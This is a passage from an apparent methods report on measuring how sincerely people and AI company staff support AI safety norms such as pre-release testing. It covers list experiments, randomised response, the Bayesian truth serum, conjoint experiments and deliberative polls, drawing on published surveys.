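An employee may feel pressure to exaggerate her support for a testing rule or to hide it, depending on her company and team. In a survey, the false answers in each direction partly cancel out. Suppose 60 of 100 employees support the rule, but 15 of them deny it, while 20 of the 40 who don't support it say they do. The survey then shows 65% support, which is only five points too high, even though 35 of the 100 answers are false.

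### How a list experiment works

In a list experiment, people report only how many statements on a list they agree with, so no single answer is revealed. Researchers randomly divide the respondents into two groups. At an AI company, the control group might see these four statements:

- Staff should spend more days in the office.
- Staff should spend more days at home.
- Staff should have time to read new research.
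- AI conferences have become too large.

The treatment group sees the same four statements plus a fifth: "It is acceptable to release a model without testing it for dangerous capabilities." An employee who answers "three" does not reveal whether the fifth statement is one of the three.

Because chance decided who saw which list, the two groups should agree with about the same number of the first four statements. Any difference between their averages should come from the fifth, so

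p = mean of the treatment group − mean of the control group

where p is the share who agree with the sensitive statement. If the averages are 2.4 and 2.1, then 30% of the staff think it acceptable to release an untested model. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* describes a well-known study from 1997 in which Americans counted how many things on a list upset them. The averages were 2.37 with "a black family moving in next door" on the list and 1.95 without it, which suggests that 42% would have been upset.

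Besides random assignment, the calculation requires two assumptions, which Blair and colleagues set out in their supplement. The first is that the extra statement does not change how people respond to the other four. This might fail if a statement about dangerous capabilities makes the one about conferences seem trivial, so that fewer people count it. The second is that people count the extra statement truthfully. This might fail if someone anxious not to seem reckless reports a low number to avoid being associated with that statement.

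People can also lose the protection of the list. An employee who agrees with all five statements reveals her opinion by answering "five", so she may say "four" instead. The example makes this less likely by including two statements about the office and home, because few people would accept both. Someone who agrees with none of the five also reveals her opinion, which matters if her colleagues regard testing as red tape. The statement about reading time makes this less likely, because almost everyone would accept it.

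Careless respondents cause a different error. Numbers picked at random average 2 on a list of four items and 2.5 on a list of five, so random answers add half an item to the difference, whatever the respondents believe. If 10% of respondents answer this way and only 4% of the others accept untested releases, the estimate is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 50%, or 8.6%, more than double the rate among those others.

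Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that checked list experiments against records of what each respondent had done. In a study of tax evasion by Ugandan firms, about 18% of the reports of evasion from the list were false, compared with 5% of those from a direct question. In a study of voting, the list was also less accurate than a direct question, apparently because people gave a plausible number without working through the statements.

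### The cost in precision

Even a list experiment that works perfectly gives a rough answer. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance, is

SE = √(s²/n₁ + s²/n₂)

where s is the standard deviation of the counts and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of one item, the standard error is 0.063, so the 95% margin is 1.96 × 0.063, or about 12 percentage points. A direct question put to all 1,000 people has a margin of about 3 points. The list experiment would need about 16,000 people to match it.

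Suppose the list gives an estimate that 30% of employees find untested releases acceptable, while a direct question to another 1,000 employees gives 18%. The margin of error on this 12-point gap is nearly 13 points, so chance could explain it, and the gap isn't strong evidence that people hide this opinion.

Most surveys of AI experts are too small for this method. If Schuett and colleagues had split their 51 experts into two groups, the margin of error would have been about 55 percentage points. With the 4,260 responses that O'Donovan and colleagues analysed, it would be 6 points, which is small enough to detect a large bias but not a modest one.

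A direct question can give a more accurate estimate than a list experiment, even if its answers are biased, because its margin of error is smaller. Blair and colleagues calculated that with 1,000 respondents, a list experiment is usually more accurate only if the direct question is off by more than 5.6 points (first printed as 5.5 and corrected in a later *Errata*). The bias would have to exceed 16 points for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Of the 264 list experiments they analysed, 98 were so small that a direct question would probably have been more accurate.

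Researchers can reduce the margin by giving everyone two lists and adding the sensitive statement to the first list for half the respondents and to the second for the other half. This double list experiment roughly halves the variance, which would reduce the 12-point margin to about 9. They can also ask everyone directly first and use the list only for people who don't admit to the opinion. In published applications, this reduced the variance by 12% to 50%.

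None of this shows who misreports. If some employees exaggerate their support for testing and others hide it, comparing the list with the direct question shows only the net effect, which was five points in the earlier example. Researchers could run the comparison separately for safety and product staff, but a list experiment with 2,000 people can't reliably detect even a simple difference in opinion between two groups unless it exceeds 20 points.

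### Answering with the help of a die

Randomised response, which Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, protects people by mixing chance into their answers. EGAP describes a study of militants in Nigeria in which each respondent rolled a die where the interviewer couldn't see it. People who rolled a one said "no", people who rolled a six said "yes", and everyone else answered truthfully. The interviewer therefore couldn't tell whether a "yes" was a truthful answer or the result of rolling a six.

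The share of people who say "yes" is

λ = c + t × π

where c is the chance that the die forces a "yes", t is the chance that it calls for the truth, and π is the share for whom the true answer is "yes". Rearranging gives

π = (λ − c) / t

With the die, c is 1/6 and t is 4/6. If 30% of an AI company's staff say "yes" when asked whether untested releases are acceptable, then π, the estimated share who actually think so, is (0.300 − 0.167) / 0.667, or 20%. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is about 4 points, much smaller than the list experiment's 12.

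The difficulty is getting people to follow the instructions. An employee who rolls a six has to say that untested releases are acceptable even if she finds the idea appalling, and she may refuse. If only 12% say "yes", the formula gives an impossible estimate of −7%. Bursztyn and colleagues note that such refusals can produce negative estimates in real studies.

In the crosswise version, respondents see the sensitive question beside a harmless one, such as whether their mother was born in the first three months of the year. They report only whether their two answers are the same, so nobody has to say "yes" to anything embarrassing. But the instructions are harder to follow, and people who answer at random pull the estimate towards 50%.

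Trust is also a problem. In one study that Bursztyn and colleagues cite, more than 79% of participants said they had completely understood the instructions for randomised response, but fewer than 23% trusted it to keep them anonymous. Engineers at an AI company would probably follow the arithmetic better than most people, but they might also more easily imagine how someone could trace an answer sent from a work laptop.

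### Paying for answers that prove surprisingly common

Researchers can pay people for honest answers to factual questions because they can check the answers, but opinions have no correct answer to check against. In 2004 Dražen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a method for rewarding honest opinions, called the Bayesian truth serum. According to Bursztyn and colleagues, it rewards answers that are more common than other people predicted.

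Each person gives her own answer and predicts what share of the group will give each possible answer. Her score is

score = ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α × Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

where k is the answer she gave, x̄ₖ is the share of people who gave it, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The first term is positive if her answer proves more common than people predicted. The second term rewards accurate predictions. It compares her own prediction yⱼ for each answer with the actual share, and is zero if she is exactly right and negative otherwise. The positive number α sets how much accuracy counts.

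The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. For example, everyone at an AI company might know that either half or a tenth of the staff think untested releases are acceptable, and consider the two possibilities equally likely. This opinion is five times as common in the first case, so an employee who holds it puts the odds at five to one that half the staff do. She therefore predicts that 43% of her colleagues agree with her. By the same reasoning, an employee who thinks untested releases are unacceptable predicts that 24% consider them acceptable.

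If everyone else answers honestly, the first term of the score is as follows.

| Answer given | If half the staff find untested releases acceptable | If a tenth do |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | +0.43 | −0.95 |
| Unacceptable | −0.27 | +0.20 |

At odds of five to one, the employee who finds untested releases acceptable can expect +0.20 for saying so and −0.19 for denying it. Her colleague who finds them unacceptable can expect +0.03 for telling the truth and −0.45 for lying. Both do better by answering truthfully, even though one of them probably holds a minority opinion.

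The proof assumes a large group of people who start with the same beliefs about the possible distributions of opinion and differ only in what they infer from their own opinion. They must also expect the others to answer honestly, and they must care more about their score than about whatever makes the question sensitive. A few dollars won't persuade an employee who fears for her job to answer honestly, because the method doesn't hide her answer. Hardly anyone could work out the scores unaided, so most participants would have to take the researchers' word that honesty raises their expected score.

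Pluralistic ignorance can make the serum reward lying, in the situation where honest answers matter most. In the invented company, 80 of 100 researchers favour asking for a delay after a missed test, but most supporters guessed that only 30 did. A supporter who made that guess and expects her colleagues to predict 40% thinks support will be rarer than predicted. She would therefore expect a score of ln(0.30/0.40), or −0.29, for admitting her support and ln(0.70/0.60), or +0.15, for pretending to oppose the rule.

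### How large the bias usually is

Blair and colleagues tried to collect every list experiment from the first in 1984 to the end of 2017, and found 487. For 264 of these, they could compare the list with a direct question and knew whether the original researchers had expected people to overreport or underreport. The table shows how far, on average, the estimate from the direct question was above or below the estimate from the list.

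| Topic | Expected misreporting | Average difference in points | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Exaggerating | +14 | 21 |
| Criticism of authoritarian regimes | Hiding | −8 | 13 |
| Selling one's vote | Hiding | −8 | 19 |
| Having voted | Exaggerating | +7 | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | Hiding | +4 | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | Hiding | −1 | 12 |
| All topics | Exaggerating | +12 | 68 |
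| All topics | Hiding | −4 | 196 |

They conclude that the bias is typically smaller than 10 points. They were surprised to find almost no sign that people hide their prejudices. For racial prejudice, the difference was the opposite of what hiding would produce, though chance could explain it.

The main worry about claims of consensus on AI safety is that people exaggerate their support, and in studies of exaggeration the average bias was 12 points rather than 4. Nearly a third of those studies asked about authoritarian regimes, where the wrong answer can lead to prison, so 12 points is probably too high for an anonymous poll about AI. Even a bias that large would lower support for safety tests in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll only from 71% to 59%, though it would matter far more for a narrower majority.

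The bias also varies widely around the average. Blair and colleagues estimate that it is between 3 and 20 points in half of all settings where researchers expect exaggeration, and that it could plausibly reach 36. It can differ even between closely related questions. After Kenya's 2007 election, the list and the direct question gave similar figures for how many people had received money from a party or politician, but the list gave a clearly higher figure for how many had voted a certain way because of the money. Staff at an AI company might likewise admit that tests get skipped but not that they approve of skipping them.

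All these figures treat the list results as the truth, although the list has its own errors and is too imprecise to detect a moderate bias reliably. Blair and colleagues therefore suggest reading the studies cautiously, as ruling out average biases of 10 to 15 points in most areas but not smaller ones.

Studies that compare answers with official records find much larger errors for some kinds of conduct than for others. In the Ugandan study, 85% of the firms that had evaded tax denied it when asked directly. By contrast, people were fairly accurate about whether they had completed higher education. These results suggest that companies' staff may not answer truthfully when asked whether they followed a testing rule. They are weaker evidence about whether people report their opinions sincerely, since nobody can be prosecuted for thinking a rule is unnecessary.

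### Remedies that backfire

Elaborate privacy protections can make people think a question is dangerous. Bursztyn and colleagues review experiments in which randomised response made a question seem more sensitive, which may have made people more guarded. A long promise of anonymity can have the same effect. If a survey includes three paragraphs about encryption, an employee who would otherwise have answered a question about testing without much thought may start to wonder why they are there.

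Forgiving introductions, such as "Companies vary in how much they test their models", have had mixed results. They can make people more comfortable giving an unpopular answer, but they can also draw attention to how sensitive the subject is or make people think the researchers expect that answer. Bursztyn and colleagues recommend keeping them under 25 words and avoiding moral terms such as "responsible".

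Surveys can also ask respondents about other people, in the hope that they will describe themselves. *Underreporting of AI use* did this with 338 university students. About 60% said they used AI themselves, but the students put the figure for their peers at almost 90%, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*. The researchers suspect that students were ashamed to admit using AI. But students may also have overestimated how much their peers use it, as the public broadcaster KQED points out.

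A variation avoids part of this problem. Researchers ask a random half of the respondents how many others would *say* they agree with a policy, and the other half how many would *truly* agree. If half the staff surveyed at an AI company guessed that 80% of their colleagues would say they support testing, and the other half guessed that only 50% truly do, the staff would evidently suspect a lot of pretence. Their suspicion might be wrong, but the question is simple and respondents don't have to admit anything about themselves.

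Changing a survey's setting can also reduce bias without adding noise. For example, an outside organisation could survey AI company staff on their own devices and not ask for their team or job title. Leaving out those questions would prevent a comparison of safety and product staff, but it would also give the employer less information for identifying respondents.

### What other fields can tell us about AI

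No published list experiment or randomised response study appears to have measured people's views on AI safety or regulation. The nearest studies concern people's own use of AI. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) used the sensitive statement "I have used ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete a Prolific study" (Prolific is a website that pays people to take part in research). On 28 July 2026 they recruited 2,500 people, asked 504 of them directly and gave the other 1,996 a double list experiment. This shows that a large double list experiment on an AI topic is feasible with members of the public. But admitting to a shortcut that might lose someone paid work is very different from giving an opinion on what developers ought to do.

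Evidence from other fields suggests that insincerity alone is unlikely to explain large public majorities for testing. People answering an anonymous poll feel little pressure from an audience, and the usual bias is much smaller than the gap between supporters and opponents. This reasoning doesn't extend to AI company staff, whose audience has power over them and who may feel pressure in both directions.

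Comparisons between groups can mislead even when the average bias is small. In *The shadow of social desirability bias*, Li, Lü and colleagues (2026) studied whether welfare programmes in China had increased trust in local officials. Answers to a direct question suggested that they had, but in a separate survey with a list experiment the relationship disappeared or even reversed. They argue that the direction of the error is hard to predict because different kinds of people misreport to different degrees. Safety staff at an AI company, for example, might appear keener on testing than product staff only because they feel freer to say they support it.

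Li and colleagues also found that in earlier Chinese surveys, better-educated and richer people refused sensitive questions less often than others but were more likely to give false answers. Those questions concerned trust in the government, and AI researchers may not behave like the respondents in China. Still, a low refusal rate among experts would not necessarily mean that they answered candidly.

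## Testing whether support holds when it has a cost

People can sincerely support a rule without having thought about what they would give up for it, so researchers test whether they still support it when they face that tradeoff. The easiest way is to state the tradeoff in the question, and the most convincing is to make people give something up.

### Naming a cost in the question

In a September 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of US adults said they would accept slower AI development to keep safety rules. According to Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer-advocacy group, 97% in the same poll wanted safety rules in general. The 17-point drop is probably due partly to the prospect of slower development and partly to the question format, because the trade-off question gave people an alternative to choose.

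American politicians who oppose strict rules often warn of a larger drawback, losing the lead in AI to China. Between 3 and 7 April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about this trade-off. Swartz (2026), the firm's head of product, reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might give up its lead. Republicans were less keen than Democrats and independents, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it. The article lists no outside sponsor.

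A trade-off question tests support only among people who value what they would lose. In Change Research's earlier poll of 2,299 registered voters in March 2025, a majority wanted stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive, and a majority also wanted to keep America's lead. Two majorities of the same sample must overlap, so at least some voters chose rules over something they cared about.

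Support looks weaker in a March 2026 poll of 1,000 registered voters. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might allow countries like China to lead. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43%, strict rules for 33%, and 24% chose neither. Respondents compared two dangers rather than saying what anyone ought to do, so this question measures a norm less directly than Swartz's does. Both polls found more people on the side of regulation, but only Swartz's found a majority.

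A survey question can also describe the sacrifice so vaguely that hardly anyone minds it. In May 2026, Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters whether AI regulation should put protecting the public or promoting innovation first. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 80% chose protection and 19% innovation. Fox News didn't tell respondents how much innovation they would lose or whether they would notice. The AI Policy Institute's forced choices between mandatory standards and a lighter approach have the same weakness.

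### Adding the other side's arguments

A trade-off question usually names one downside, but opponents of a real law would raise several and argue that each one matters. Survey writers can imitate that debate by showing people arguments from both sides before asking them to decide.

*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, tested whether support for mandatory AI testing holds when people consider its drawbacks. It surveyed 1,202 US adults from opt-in panels between 30 July and 7 August 2025. Respondents read a proposal that would require AI programs making important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job, to pass tests run by the government or an approved third party before general use. They then rated five arguments for the proposal and five against, in alternation. The objections included higher prices, lost innovation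 and the claim that companies would fix problems faster without the government.

Between 77% and 84% of respondents found each supporting argument convincing, and between 59% and 69% found each objection convincing. The most convincing objection, at 69%, was that testing would give federal bureaucrats too much power. At the end, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it, so at least 48% (69 + 79 − 100) must have found this objection convincing and still favoured the proposal. Their support is better evidence than a plain "yes", because they accepted that the rule had a drawback.

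Some of the support was weak. Respondents also rated how acceptable the proposal was from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", and only 70% chose a number above 5. At least 9% of the sample therefore favoured a rule that they considered no better than tolerable. The survey also didn't measure support before presenting the arguments, so it can't show how many people the objections put off. It could have asked a random half of the sample without showing them any arguments, as a comparison. And since the tests covered matters like bias and data privacy, the result doesn't directly apply to tests for dangerous capabilities.

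Pollsters who favour a rule may also write weak objections to it. One remedy is to write the questions with an opponent of the rule. In 2024, critics complained about polls on SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of large AI models. The AI Policy Institute's director then wrote new questions with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation. The institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that supporters still outnumbered opponents by 2.5 to one.

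### Choosing between whole proposals

Respondents can easily guess what a trade-off question is testing, and some will give the answer that sounds responsible. A conjoint experiment makes this harder by asking people to choose between proposals whose features vary at random. Researchers then use many such choices to estimate how much each feature matters.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a conjoint experiment with 14,239 adults in seven countries. The survey firm Dynata ran it in December 2025 with members of its online panels. Each proposal for regulating AI had three features:

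- Its purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it.
- It would apply at either the national or the international level.

Respondents compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. They chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7.

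The main result is a difference between marginal means. The marginal mean of a feature is the share of all proposals with that feature that respondents chose:

marginal mean = chosen proposals with the feature / all proposals with the feature

If a feature made no difference, its marginal mean would be 50%, since people chose one of every two proposals. The mean was about 56% for safety and about 44% for innovation, a gap of 12.5 points. Proposals from governments led those from technology firms by about 3 points, and international proposals led national ones by the same amount. The safety gap varied a great deal between countries but hardly at all between the workplace, policing and warfare.

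| Country | Average agreement that AI requires regulation (1–7) | Lead of safety over innovation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | 22 |
| Germany | 5.30 | 21 |
| United States | 5.40 | 17 |
| South Africa | 5.07 | 14 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | 9 |
| India | 4.77 | 3 |
| China | 5.59 | 1 |
| All seven | 5.28 | 12 |

Support for regulating AI was well above the scale's midpoint of 4 everywhere. It was highest in China, where the preference for safety was weakest. Many Chinese respondents may want regulation that helps the industry grow, so anyone who had polled them only on whether AI needs rules would have badly misjudged their priorities.

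The safety gap was not quite statistically significant in China (p = 0.072) or India. Both gaps became significant when Lundgren and Tallberg removed the survey weights, so people in each country may well have a small preference for safety. A large preference is unlikely, at least in China, where the upper end of the margin of error is a gap of about 3 points.

Safety also mattered less to people Lundgren and Tallberg call elites, who have high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job. The gap was 8.5 points smaller among the 1,632 elites than among the 6,446 people with none of these characteristics. This comparison was exploratory, and differences between countries may explain part of the difference. For example, 48% of Indian respondents had a high income by the study's definition, compared with 13% of Germans, so Indians may be overrepresented among the elites. These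 elites are also not AI experts, so the result doesn't show what people who build AI would choose.

Some respondents seem to have chosen without much thought. Overall, respondents picked "Proposal 1" 56% of the time, so a proposal's position affected their choices nearly as much as its purpose did. This doesn't bias the safety gap, because safety appeared equally often in both positions. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but the results were similar among those who passed.

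### Why 56% is not a majority for safety

The marginal means were 56% for safety and 44% for innovation, but in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so nobody could choose between the two. If both were about safety, one had to win and the other had to lose, which pulls the marginal mean towards 50% whatever people think. The figures are therefore not the shares of people who preferred safety or innovation.

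We can correct for this. Let w be the share of direct contests, meaning pairs with different purposes, that safety won. Direct contests made up the other 57% of pairs, so

gap = 0.57 × (2w − 1)

With a gap of 0.125, w is 61%. In the United States it is about 65%, still well below the 80% who put protecting the public first in the Fox News poll. The questions and samples differ, but a conjoint experiment would probably give a lower figure even if the same people answered both. This is because respondents who care about safety may choose an innovation proposal for its other features, and careless choices push the result towards 50%.

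Even the 61% is a share of choices, not people, and people with strong preferences have more influence on it. Suppose that 40 out of 100 people care so much about safety that they always choose the safety proposal. The other 60 mildly prefer innovation but care more about who develops the rules and at what level. They consider the purpose only if the two proposals match on both.

In a quarter of direct contests, the other features match, and the 60 all choose innovation. In the remaining three-quarters they choose on other grounds, so they pick the safety proposal half the time by chance. Out of every 100 choices in direct contests, the safety proposal therefore wins

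40 + 60 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 62.5

Safety would have the higher marginal mean by about 14 points, slightly more than in the real experiment, even though 60% of these people prefer innovation.

The real respondents may be very different from those in this example, and a majority of them may well prefer safety. Researchers could check by looking only at pairs that differ only in purpose. Even people with a mild preference would then have to choose by purpose, so 60% would choose innovation in the example. About one pair in seven should qualify, or roughly 18,000 pairs in Lundgren and Tallberg's data.

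Lundgren and Tallberg argue that the American approach, with its emphasis on innovation, self-regulation and national rules, is the least consistent with public preferences. A politician might reasonably take their averages seriously, because voters with strong views are more likely to act on those views. But to claim that most people share a norm, researchers need to count how many people support it.

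The experiment also tested broad aims instead of specific norms, so two people who choose "people's safety against AI harms" may want different rules. A conjoint experiment on the testing norm could vary who runs the test, what result blocks a release and how long the test delays it. Researchers could then estimate how long a delay people would accept. If outside testing raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 15 percentage points and each month of delay lowered it by 3, a five-month delay would cancel out the gain from testing.

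### Asking what people would pay

Survey writers can include a price in a conjoint experiment or ask about money directly. They might ask each respondent whether they would pay an extra $5, $20 or $50 a year, with the amount chosen at random, for AI services if outside specialists tested every model first. If 70% accept $5, 50% accept $20 and 20% accept $50, the median willingness to pay is $20, meaning half the respondents would pay at least that much.

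A price is easier to compare with other costs than "slower innovation", and respondents can imagine paying it themselves. But nobody collects the money, so respondents can agree to a price they wouldn't actually pay. A refusal is also hard to interpret. A person can fully support the norm and still refuse, either because they can't afford the payment or because they think the company should bear the cost.

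Economists sometimes calculate what people should be willing to pay instead of asking them. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* starts from the value US policymakers place on a life, roughly $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death would then be worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year. The paper suggests that spending about 5% of national output each year on reducing catastrophic risk could be justified. This may be a good argument for the policy, but it doesn't show that the public would accept the expense. A survey could test that by asking people whether they would pay $5,000 a year.

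### Choices with real money or effort

The strongest test of support is whether people will give up money or time, because doing so is better evidence than saying they would. Researchers could pay each respondent a $10 bonus and let her keep it or give part of it to an organisation that tests AI models. They could also offer to forward a letter to her representative in Congress if she spent ten minutes writing it.

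Outside surveys, few people seem to have done much about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete (2025)* argues that prominent warnings about AI risk have not mobilised the public, and finds little strong evidence that they increased interest in regulation. It suggests that people respond badly to talk of existential risk, so campaigners should talk about more concrete harms instead.

Inaction is weak evidence that people don't support a rule. A voter may want AI companies to test their models but see that her letter would hardly change the outcome, or she may distrust the organisation asking her for $10. A fairer experiment would give a second group the same chance to write or donate in support of a rule that nearly everyone accepts, such as testing medicines before sale. If 12% wrote a letter about medicines and 10% wrote one about AI, the low figure for AI would reflect people's reluctance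 to write letters more than their opinion of the rule.

For the staff of AI companies, the most important downside of a safety norm is a delayed release. Survey researchers can't impose a delay, so evidence on whether support would survive one has to come from what companies do when they face competition.

### Asking again, after time or discussion

People can also drop a norm without facing any cost, because they never thought much about it. Researchers can check for this by asking the same people again some months later. Two polls of different people can't show how many switched, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If 70% support a testing rule in both January and June, nobody may have changed their mind, or 20% of people may have stopped supporting the rule while another 20% started, leaving only 50% who supported it both times.

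Separate polls can still reveal changes in overall opinion. Change Research found majorities for stricter rules in both March 2025 and April 2026, although the trade-offs differed slightly. Meanwhile, general views of AI became much less favourable. In Napolitan News Service's polls, voters who thought AI programs good for America led those who thought them bad by 20 points in July 2025, but the two groups were equal by March 2026. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who see AI as riskier prefer safety more strongly. Both researchers expect preferences to change as people experience AI's effects. Support for a safety norm could therefore fall if AI came to seem less threatening.

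Deliberative polls test whether people still support a norm after learning more about it and discussing the arguments. Researchers bring together a sample of the public and give them balanced briefing materials. Participants then discuss the issue in small groups and question experts. Researchers measure their opinions before and after, and ideally compare them with those of a control group that didn't take part. This is more demanding than reading ten short arguments, because participants have to answer objections from people who disagree with them.

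There have been at least two deliberative polls on AI since 2025. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 event at which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals from Colorado's AI law, with control groups of 273 and 67. The topics included the legal responsibilities of companies that develop or use AI to make decisions about jobs, housing and healthcare. Groups this small can reveal only large effects. If about half of each group supported a proposal, the margin of error on the difference between participants and controls would be about 9 points for the national groups and about 18 for Colorado.

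The other event, in November 2025, had 503 participants from the United States and India and concerned AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were open to these riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. Deliberation therefore did more than raise or lower support, because participants also set a condition for accepting uses that worried them. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies took part in the project, which gave them an interest in the outcome, although academics and civil-society groups checked the briefing materials.

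Opinions formed in a discussion may also fade. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin describes a deliberation experiment on subjects other than AI, with a follow-up a year later, at the US mid-term elections, to see whether participants' considered views influenced their votes. A similar follow-up would make deliberative polls on AI more informative, but they would still show what the public might think after learning more about AI, which most people have not had the chance to do.

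### What price is a fair test

People can sincerely support a norm and still set it aside when following it would require a large sacrifice. Someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend because her child needs to go to hospital may still take promises seriously. Likewise, a manager who would delay a release by two months for safety tests, but not by two years, has a norm that would guide her choices in many realistic cases. She might say she never meant the rule to be absolute. Her support is better described as ceremonial if she gives up the tests to save a few days.

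To test support for a norm fairly, a survey question should name a downside about as large as the one faced by the people who have to follow it. If outside testing takes six weeks, the question should mention six weeks. Losing the lead in AI to China would be a far larger downside, and a voter who rejects that trade-off may still want companies to test their models. The trade-off can also be too easy to accept. Slower innovation may mainly affect companies, so a voter's willingness to accept it reveals less than the same answer from a manager whose own product would be late.

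The manager's answer may also depend on her rivals. She might accept a six-week delay if they had to test too, but not if they could use those six weeks to overtake her. This would suggest that her preference for testing is conditional, as Bicchieri's account of social norms requires, rather than that her support is insincere. Survey writers should therefore ask about the same delay twice, once where rivals must also test and once where they don't have to.

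It is also better to report support for several sizes of drawback than for only one. Suppose 90% of managers support testing when the question mentions no delay, 80% when testing takes six weeks, 45% when it takes six months and 10% when it takes two years. If tests really take about six weeks, the 80% is the figure to cite. The 10% would matter only if someone proposed tests that took two years.

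## Comparing stated norms with conduct

People answering a survey question about a six-week delay only have to imagine the delay. Researchers can also look at what people and companies do, which is harder to fake than an answer. But conduct can be ambiguous too, because an engineer may believe in a rule she has no power to follow, and a company may follow a rule because the law requires it, even if nobody there believes in it.

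### Asking about belief, conduct and colleagues

*Normative dissonance in science* (Anderson, Martinson and De Vries, 2007) compared beliefs with reported conduct in a survey of 3,247 early- and mid-career scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health. According to the Center for Effective Global Action's *How closely do we conform to Merton's norms?*, the survey asked how far the scientists agreed with the traditional norms of science, how far they followed those norms themselves, and how far other scientists did. The norms, described by the sociologist Robert Merton, include sharing results and judging a claim on its merits rather than by who made it. *Who Believes in the Storybook Image of the Scientist?* lists their opposites, such as secrecy and dogmatism.

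*The Weak Spots in Contemporary Science (and How to Fix Them)* (Wicherts, 2017) reports that over 90% of the scientists accepted the norms, while around 30% said they did not always follow them, so at least 20% must have accepted norms they sometimes broke. The scientists judged their peers much more harshly than themselves, with more than 60% believing that their peers mostly valued quantity over quality, secrecy over sharing, and self-promotion over knowledge.

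These answers are hard to reconcile. If 70% of scientists always follow the norms, then the typical scientist does, and the 60% who said otherwise have misjudged their peers. If the 60% are right, many of those who claimed to follow the norms overrated their own conduct. Other surveys suggest that both errors occur. *Bounded research ethicality* found that researchers rate themselves above others in their field at following good practice. *Survey of open science practices and attitudes in the social sciences* found that scholars underestimate how many of their colleagues have posted data or code online. Both errors exaggerate the gap between researchers' own conduct and their colleagues'.

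Agreement also depends on how general the norms are. *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture* asked about specific practices and found that only small majorities supported sharing, scepticism and judging work on its merits. A small majority even thought researchers should change their interests to get funding.

The same three questions would work at an AI company. For the rule about asking for a delay after a missed test, they might be:

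1. Should a researcher ask for a delay when she learns that a model has skipped the test?
2. The last time you learned this, did you ask for a delay?
3. Out of every ten colleagues who learn this, how many ask for a delay?

Question 2 needs an option for people who have never been in this situation, or their "no" will be mistaken for a breach. Question 3 is about typical colleagues because asking whether people know a rule-breaker would make rule-breaking seem more common than it is. Roy and Edwards (2023) surveyed 244 holders of a prestigious US graduate fellowship, more than half of them in computer science and engineering, for *NSF Fellows' perceptions about incentives, research misconduct, and scientific integrity*. About 17% admitted to academic cheating, but 31% knew directly of graduate peers who had cheated. Both figures could be accurate, because several people can know of the same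 cheater. If 5% of students cheat and each student knows ten others well enough to find out, about 40% will know someone who cheats.

The combination of answers is more informative than any one of them. The figures below are invented.

| Should ask for a delay | Did ask | Say colleagues ask | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 80% | Staff hold the norm and follow it |
| 90% | 30% | 25% | Asking is risky or pointless, or staff wait for others to ask first |
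| 90% | 85% | 25% | Staff overstate their own conduct or misjudge their colleagues |
| 40% | 85% | 80% | Staff follow the rule for another reason, such as fear of dismissal |

If the company records such requests, researchers can check the second column against those records. In the third row, for example, many recorded requests would suggest that staff had misjudged their colleagues, while few would suggest that staff had overstated their own conduct.

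### Whether reading a code changes decisions

Professional bodies write codes of ethics partly to influence what their members do. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this for the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which had just revised its code for the first time since 1992. The researchers gave 63 software-engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short dilemmas, most of them based on posts in an online forum for developers. Participants imagined that they had joined a new company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text.

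Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a car's pollution only when it detected an inspection. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code said they would write software to evade a test, as did 21 of the 56 who didn't see it. Together they made up 40% of the professionals, although 100 of the 105 professionals also said that ethical behaviour was probably or definitely important for success in an organisation.

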